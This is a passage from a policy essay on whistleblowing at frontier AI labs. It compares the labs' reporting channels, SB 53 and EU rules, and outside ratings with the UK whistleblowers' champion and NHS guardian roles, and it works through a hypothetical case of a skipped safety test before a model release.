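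It is also hard to know which labs the law covers. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff from the research organisation METR, explain that the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The stricter rules for large developers also depend on revenue. Kodama and Chen give OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of companies under Californian and European rules. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, published three days before the guide, on 26 January 2026, identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Labs often keep their computing figures private, which may explain the difference. More labs have probably crossed the threshold since then, but an employee shouldn't have to work out how much computing her employer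 has used to learn whether she is owed a monthly update.

The protection against detriment ("retaliation" in American law) is stronger than the duty to run a channel. A covered employee who sues must show that reporting the danger was probably a contributing factor in how the developer treated her. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief before it decides the case, and in doing so must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An early injunction would partly meet Francis's objection that remedies come too late, but only for employees willing to go to court.

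Nobody has the job of inspecting the internal channel. The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million cover a developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework, but not one that fails to run an anonymous process. From 2027 the Attorney General must give the legislature yearly anonymised information about the employee reports his office has reviewed, which will not include reports that never leave the company. Illinois has passed similar provisions in SB 315, including the anonymous channel and monthly updates.

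### The European code and the White House accord

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 of the code, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, gives examples of a healthy risk culture. They include telling workers about the whistleblower protection policy every year and making it readily available, for instance on the company's website, but a lab could do both and still have a poor policy.

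The EU Whistleblowing Directive does more, because it is law. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries where it has at least 50 employees gives some idea of the directive's effect. OpenAI extends protection to former employees, job applicants and suppliers in those countries, and lets people ask for a meeting with the compliance team. It will not reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. It also recognises that the law may protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the company and the authorities failed to act in time. AIWI notes that the consent rule appears only in this appendix, so staff in San Francisco can't tell whether they have the same protection.

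The White House accord of September 2026 deals with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is unclear whether the accord covers employees' concerns. A lab could bring its reporting channel under the accord easily enough, for example by asking the auditor to test it, but nobody could compel a lab to do so because the accord is voluntary.

### How outsiders rate the policies

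The Future of Life Institute's comparison is the most detailed. It scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Most of these come from an international standard, the EU directive and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and some were added specifically for AI. The criteria fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the five group scores.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
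|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Concerns specific to AI | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The first three labs' scores are too close to rank them. The institute gives OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way contact, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks on this point would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. The institute also gives OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, whereas AIWI lists the lack of a separate process as a gap in the policy. The policy's text supports AIWI's reading, since it mentions only a check for conflicts of interest and says the Audit Committee may be notified. The institute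 may have relied on OpenAI's survey answers.

Missing information counts as zero, so the scores measure openness as well as quality. Much of Google's and Meta's scores comes from answers that nobody outside the companies can verify, and xAI's score comes from its 2025 survey. A lab with a good policy would score badly if it kept the policy private and didn't answer surveys.

The zeros for governance are more informative, because the labs had every reason to mention anything that would have earned them points. No lab got credit for measuring how well its system works or for having it independently certified. Only Meta got credit for training. All five labs scored zero for monitoring people for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. OpenAI may send a message after 30 to 45 days, but that would miss a bad year-end appraisal like the trader's. At least one UK bank was already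 monitoring people for long enough in 2018.

In a separate part of the index, the institute assesses whether staff can speak up in practice. It considers it good practice for a company to run an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Judged by its 2025 staff survey, the NHS in England would narrowly meet that threshold for concerns about unsafe clinical practice but miss it for concerns in general. The institute credits Anthropic with publicly renouncing non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024. It criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which it thinks undermines a reasonable written policy.

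Independent reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. Whistleblowing is only part of that grade, which also reflects each company's legal structure.

With help from lawyers and whistleblowing scholars, AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU directive and with principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In January 2026 it judged that the new version wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision, so the changes may not be due to AIWI's advice. AIWI welcomed the compliance team's larger role in the new version, because lawyers who handle complaints have a duty to protect the company.

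AIWI also found that the policy omitted several of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI must still follow the law, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect monthly updates. AIWI found no right of appeal, no clear sign that the compliance team is independent of executives, and no assurance that the promises against retaliation add any legally enforceable protection to what the law already provides.

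The two assessments are not independent, since AIWI supported the institute's work on whistleblowing policies and used the institute's data in its own assessment. Both also focus on what the labs have written. No regulator has reviewed the labs' procedures as the FCA did with banks' procedures in 2018.

There is little evidence of what employees think of these channels. AIWI, which is campaigning for labs to publish their policies, says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust them. It advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally first. AIWI's better argument is that the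 US Supreme Court has ruled that people who report only inside their company, and not to the financial regulator, lack protection from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law.

### The labs' channels beside the UK roles

The labs' arrangements most resemble the UK roles in how they accept reports and differ most in what happens afterwards. The table compares the labs' published arrangements with the functions of the champion and the guardian. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give the reporter monthly updates and directors quarterly reports.

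| Function | Champion in a bank or insurer | Guardian in the NHS | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-level owner | The champion, normally a non-executive director | A non-executive lead supports the guardian | No named director; board committees may hear of serious cases | No named director; the whole board gets quarterly updates | No director publicly named |
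| Person to approach | Staff use the firm's other channels | The guardian | A manager, the compliance team or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Channels in Google's and Meta's codes of conduct; xAI publishes none |
| Follow-up | Oversees whether the firm gives feedback | Presses managers for a response and tells the worker | Update within 30 days for misconduct; notice at the end of a safety review | Prompt investigation, but no stated deadline for feedback | No published deadline |
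| Detriment check | Oversees the policies against it, not each case | Asks the worker, but on no fixed date | Possible contact 30 to 45 days after some misconduct cases | Promises protection, but no stated check | No published check |
| Outside check | The FCA and PRA | The Care Quality Commission and NHS England | No routine inspection; staff can go to the Attorney General | A roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures | No routine inspection known |

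## What an AI lab could adopt from each role

Several writers have proposed a better contact for AI lab employees who are worried about safety. None appears to have used the whistleblowers' champion or the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian as a model, so the case for copying either role must depend on its record in the UK.

### Existing proposals for AI labs

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes the role closest to the champion. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works, and it reports to the board rather than to senior executives. It would be separate from the people who build models and from the risk and compliance staff who monitor them. Schuett suggests that it could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. He accepts that senior management can undermine the team's independence, and that the team is useful only if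 its auditors can recognise bad practices.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives the job of hearing staff concerns to an ethics board instead. In its example, an engineer finds a severe safety flaw in a model, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could tell the ethics board, which could report the case to the company's directors, and they could take it up with management. This works only if staff know and trust the ethics board and at least one of its members has relevant expertise. But a committee is harder to confide in than one person, and it may not meet before the release.

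The proposal closest to the guardian role comes from *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence. The paper recommends a dissent channel for technical staff, with a surrogate who speaks for dissenters so they can stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve concerns as well as report them. NHS guardians already speak for staff in this way, but they have no power to resolve concerns.

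*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators who assess a lab from within report significant concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety. They would then take serious or unresolved concerns to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to a government. According to the paper, the steps outside the lab may be difficult to establish while the assessments are voluntary.

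Other proposals include reporting channels outside the lab. In 2024 current and former lab employees signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Call on AI companies* quotes its demand for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also mentions a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients of reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends that a government programme pay rewards, protect whistleblowers, accept anonymous reports, have enough staff and money, and advise people who are still deciding whether to report. That advice is much like a guardian's first conversation with a worker.

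The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta full marks for an "ombudsperson channel", but these labs may not have an ombudsperson. The institute defines the channel as one run by an outside whistleblowing provider, which could be just a hotline. When it asked labs in 2025 who could receive reports, none of the published answers included an ombudsperson. Google listed a dedicated ethics or whistleblowing officer but did not describe the job.

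### A director who answers for the system

Any lab with a board can name one director as its champion. In UK banks, this made it clear who was responsible, and the regulators could act against a champion who neglected the job. The arrangement worked badly at Barclays, where the champion depended on executives for information.

Labs need the same clarity about who is responsible for whistleblowing. When the Future of Life Institute asked in its 2025 survey who had primary responsibility for it, OpenAI and Google each gave three answers: the board or its audit committee, the compliance or legal department, and human resources. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted to end this kind of divided responsibility.

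Few labs face a regulator that approves their directors or can fine a director for failing to take reasonable steps. A lab could partly make up for this by copying the conditions that the regulators placed on Barclays. Its champion would sign a yearly statement that the record of cases, retaliation claims and attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers was complete, and the lab would publish the statement without the case details. A director who signed a false statement would risk embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but these are weaker deterrents than the FCA's powers. The champion should also have to approve any cut to a whistleblower's pay, equity or role, and any attempt to trace an anonymous report.

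Choosing the director can be hard when a lab belongs to a larger company. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. A director of the parent company is the better choice because they would have power over the lab, provided that a guardian inside the lab can supply the knowledge of its work that the director might lack. A director of the subsidiary might know the work but have no power over the parent.

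### A person staff can approach

The NHS has shown that workers will use a guardian even when they distrust their managers. Guardians struggled when their employers gave them too little time, and some hid the role to keep the number of cases down. The National Guardian's Office reported in 2025 that more NHS trusts were appointing full-time guardians. A leading lab can easily afford a full-time post, a private room and a budget, so it would have no good excuse for giving its guardian too little time.

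The guardian should accept concerns even when no rule has been broken. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) similarly argues that legal protection should not depend on a breach of company policy. Contractors should be able to use the guardian too. The California report warns that protecting contractors may require additional reporting channels, but a guardian already in post can hear their concerns at little extra cost.

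Confidential technical information is a bigger problem for an AI lab than for a hospital. An engineer can tell a guardian employed by the lab about an unreleased model without taking trade secrets outside the company. But labs may restrict such details even among their own staff, so the guardian needs clearance in advance. Otherwise the engineer might have to break a security rule to explain the concern.

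The guardian also needs technical help quickly. A head of nursing can read a staffing rota, but experts may disagree about whether a test result for one version of a model still applies after further training. The guardian should not settle such questions, for the same reason that NHS guardians don't judge whether a ward is safe, so the lab should agree terms with a few experts, inside and outside the company, who will answer within a day. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said its whistleblowing function could consult internal AI experts confidentially, and Google said it also had AI experts within the function and a budget for outside ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a service called Third Opinion, which connects insiders anonymously with independent experts. Without the lab's records, though, an outside expert can probably answer only general questions.

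Anonymity is also harder to protect in small teams. If only six people know that a team skipped a test, a manager has only six suspects, and what the engineer knows can identify her even if a surrogate speaks for her. The guardian can ask for records from several releases at once so that the request doesn't point to one team. This may delay identification, but the engineer should assume that her manager will eventually guess who raised the concern.

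### Appointment and access to the board

Neither UK role is a good model for appointments, because the bank chooses its own champion and the chief executive can choose the guardian. Having ministers appoint the champion, as in Scotland, would avoid this, but a private lab is unlikely to let a government choose one of its directors.

The best available option is for the lab's non-executive directors to choose the champion, who would then lead a panel with staff representatives to appoint the guardian through open competition. The guardian should have a fixed term that only the non-executives can end early, which would protect a full-time guardian who has no other job at the company to return to. This protection would be much weaker at a lab whose founder controls the board, because the founder could replace the non-executives.

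Access to the board matters as much as the appointment. Most NHS guardians can contact a non-executive director directly. A lab's guardian needs to be able to reach the champion the same day, without telling an executive first, because the lab could prepare and release a model between two quarterly board reports.

### Checks for detriment

NHS guardians have no set date for asking people who spoke up whether they have been treated worse for it. A lab could do better by running regular checks like those at one UK bank, since it already has the pay and promotion records it would need. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison received credit for such monitoring.

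The checks would have to cover harms that are less common in a hospital. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that equity makes up much of the pay at leading labs but that legislation does not explicitly protect it. AIWI also cites a LessWrong post claiming that exit agreements had bound over 500 former OpenAI employees not to criticise the company, under threat of losing vested equity. An employer's control over visa sponsorship is another risk for employees who are not US citizens.

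Finding risks is part of a safety researcher's job, so an employer may argue that a researcher's warning was ordinary work and not a protected act. The law calls such warnings "duty speech", and protection for them varies between US states. A dated record from the guardian might help show that the researcher had raised a formal concern, though a court could still disagree.

Three, six and twelve months after someone raises a concern, the guardian should contact them and ask specifically about appraisals, equity grants and visas. The guardian should also call people who leave during that year, since the detriment may occur through their exit agreement.

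### An outside body

Nobody routinely reviews how an AI lab has handled an employee's concern. An outside body that did so would need power over the lab. The financial regulators had such power over employers, but the National Guardian's Office did not. The body would also need to act quickly. In Scotland, workers may wait months before the national officer can review their case.

A lab cannot create its own regulator, but it could pay for an independent reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with technical advisers, to hear employees' appeals. Several labs could fund the same reviewer, so that no single lab could shut the office down by withdrawing its money. But the reviewer would have only the powers the labs granted by contract.

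In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, only Google scored points for appeals, and it got half marks. Google says it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 days and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, staff may go to the board or to an outside authority. This is a firmer promise than NHS workers get under the national policy, but 90 days is far too long for a concern about a model due for release within days.

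### The workload at a lab of 4,000 staff

Guardians in NHS trusts recorded 33,609 cases in 2025/26, according to the National Guardian's Office, or about 22 per 1,000 workers. The Office's tables do not include the size of the workforce, so this rate uses an estimate of about 1.53 million staff, based on the 751,088 people who answered the 2025 NHS Staff Survey and its response rate of 49 per cent. The true rate is probably slightly lower, because the main survey excludes some temporary workers who can use guardians.

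At that rate, a lab of 4,000 staff would have 88 cases a year. If the mix were also the same, about 15 would involve safety and 36 inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, with some involving both. About 11 would be anonymous.

Converting cases into working time requires some guesses. At the Guardian Service Ltd, guardians escalated 44 per cent of cases. If an escalated case takes 20 hours, any other case takes five, and later checks for detriment add an hour and a half to each, the average is 13.1 hours per case. The guardian also needs about a day a week, or 330 hours of a 1,650-hour full-time year, to meet staff, look for patterns and write board reports.

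| Rate of cases | Cases a year | Hours on cases | Total hours | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the NHS rate | 22 | 288 | 618 | 0.4 |
| The NHS rate | 88 | 1,153 | 1,483 | 0.9 |
| Double the NHS rate | 176 | 2,306 | 2,636 | 1.6 |

The hours per case are the weakest part of this estimate. According to Parkinson, the cases that guardians don't escalate take up a large part of their workload, so five hours each may be too low. If technical disputes doubled the time for an escalated case to 40 hours, the lab would need about 1.4 posts at the NHS rate.

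The number of cases could also be much lower. Safecall's *The state of speak‑up culture in 2026* (2026) gives an average of one external report per 365 employees, which would mean 11 a year at this lab. Safecall provides reporting services, and its figure excludes concerns raised internally, so it is a low estimate for a guardian whom staff can meet in person. A lab might have more cases than a hospital if it rushes its releases, or fewer if its researchers already argue openly about safety.

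A sensible start would be one full-time guardian and a trained part-time deputy, who could cover absences and the busy days before a release. The guardian would usually have several cases open at once. The Guardian Service (2024) received 112 concerns at University Hospitals Sussex in six months and had closed 87 of them by the end. If the same proportion were still open at the lab, its guardian would have about ten unfinished cases after six months.

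If the guardian also hears complaints about bullying and pay, an engineer who has found something dangerous has some cover when visiting. Limiting the guardian to safety concerns would cut the work to about a third of a post, but anyone seen visiting would then obviously have a safety concern.

### An example: a skipped safety test

Suppose this lab plans to release a model on Friday. Its rules require a test of whether the final version could help someone make a biological weapon. On Monday an engineer discovers that her team ran the test three weeks ago, then trained the model further and never repeated the test. The release checklist marks the test as complete. Her team leader tells her that the old result still applies. Only six people have seen the test log.

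She goes to the guardian that afternoon and asks to keep her name confidential. The guardian explains that she may contact the Attorney General at any time without waiting for the lab, and suggests that she speak to an independent lawyer. The guardian also warns her that the team leader may guess who complained.

On Tuesday the guardian asks for the test records of the last four releases and sends them to an expert who has not worked on the model. The expert confirms that nobody tested the final version. They think the extra training probably made little difference, but only a new test could show that, and it would take two days.

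The guardian sends this opinion to the head of safety on Wednesday morning and asks for a reply by noon. The head of safety thinks the old result is good enough and refuses to delay. The guardian rings the champion, who leaves the scientific question aside and asks which rule allows the lab to use a result from an earlier version, but nobody can find one.

An AI lab's champion needs the power to hold a model's release for up to 72 hours so that the board's safety committee can meet. No UK champion has this power. The committee would still decide whether to release the model, because a champion who made release decisions could not independently oversee complaints about them.

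The committee meets on Thursday and orders the test. The model passes on Saturday, and the lab releases it on Tuesday, four days late. The guardian tells the engineer the result and assures her that it won't count against her, because she was right that the team had skipped the test. If a fifth of the lab's 15 yearly safety concerns led to a hold, the holds alone would delay releases by at most nine days a year. That delay matters when competitors release models frequently, but it is small compared with the risk that the test was meant to detect.

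Five months later, the team leader proposes an equity grant for the engineer that is 30 per cent smaller than her last one. The cut needs the champion's approval, so the champion compares the engineer's appraisal with those of colleagues who received full grants, finds no good reason for the smaller grant and refuses it. The guardian records a new case for detriment.

But if the safety committee votes on Thursday to release the model without the test, the guardian and the champion have no further power to stop the release. The engineer can still go to the Attorney General, whose office is unlikely to act by Friday. The independent reviewer would reach a conclusion long after the public had begun using the model.

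### Objections

A guardian's work would inevitably have some overlap with that of the lab's existing lawyers, investigators and hotline, but the job is different. Transformer saw a conflict of interest in OpenAI's use of its own legal team, and compliance staff have to judge the report, while a guardian can support the person who made it. Schuett's internal audit team would be a useful addition, because it could check each year whether the guardian's cases reached the right people. It would be less suitable as the only contact, because the auditors would then be checking their own cases.

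Others may worry that a friendly guardian would keep complaints inside the company when they ought to go to the authorities. People already tend to report internally first. *Call on AI companies* cites data from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation, though the proportion may differ for people who received no award. A guardian who explains the outside routes at the first meeting could make people more likely to use them. But a worried engineer may well wait for a sympathetic guardian to finish handling the complaint, and the model could be released by then. The guardian should therefore never ask anyone to delay an outside report, and should explain that reporting only internally may leave a person without some legal protections.

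The post could also give false reassurance, since a lab could advertise its guardian to job applicants and legislators while its managers carried on as before. This is a serious worry because NHS staff used guardians more and more without becoming more confident that their organisations would act. A lab can make this problem more visible by publishing how long managers took to respond, how often they changed something and what the later checks for detriment found. It should also survey all staff anonymously, since people who never approached the guardian may have the best reasons for distrust. Publishing this information would not make a bad lab improve, and without an outside inspector, nobody could be sure that the results were accurate.

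The hardest objection to answer is that management could capture both roles. An open appointment, a fixed term and direct access to the champion would all help, but the lab would still pay both people. It should at least pay them entirely in cash, because a guardian or champion who held equity could lose money by delaying a release and would face much the same pressure as the executives they were supposed to question. Cash pay does not help when the whole board wants to release the model. The employee then needs an outside body that can demand the test records and act before the release date, which a lab cannot create by appointing someone.
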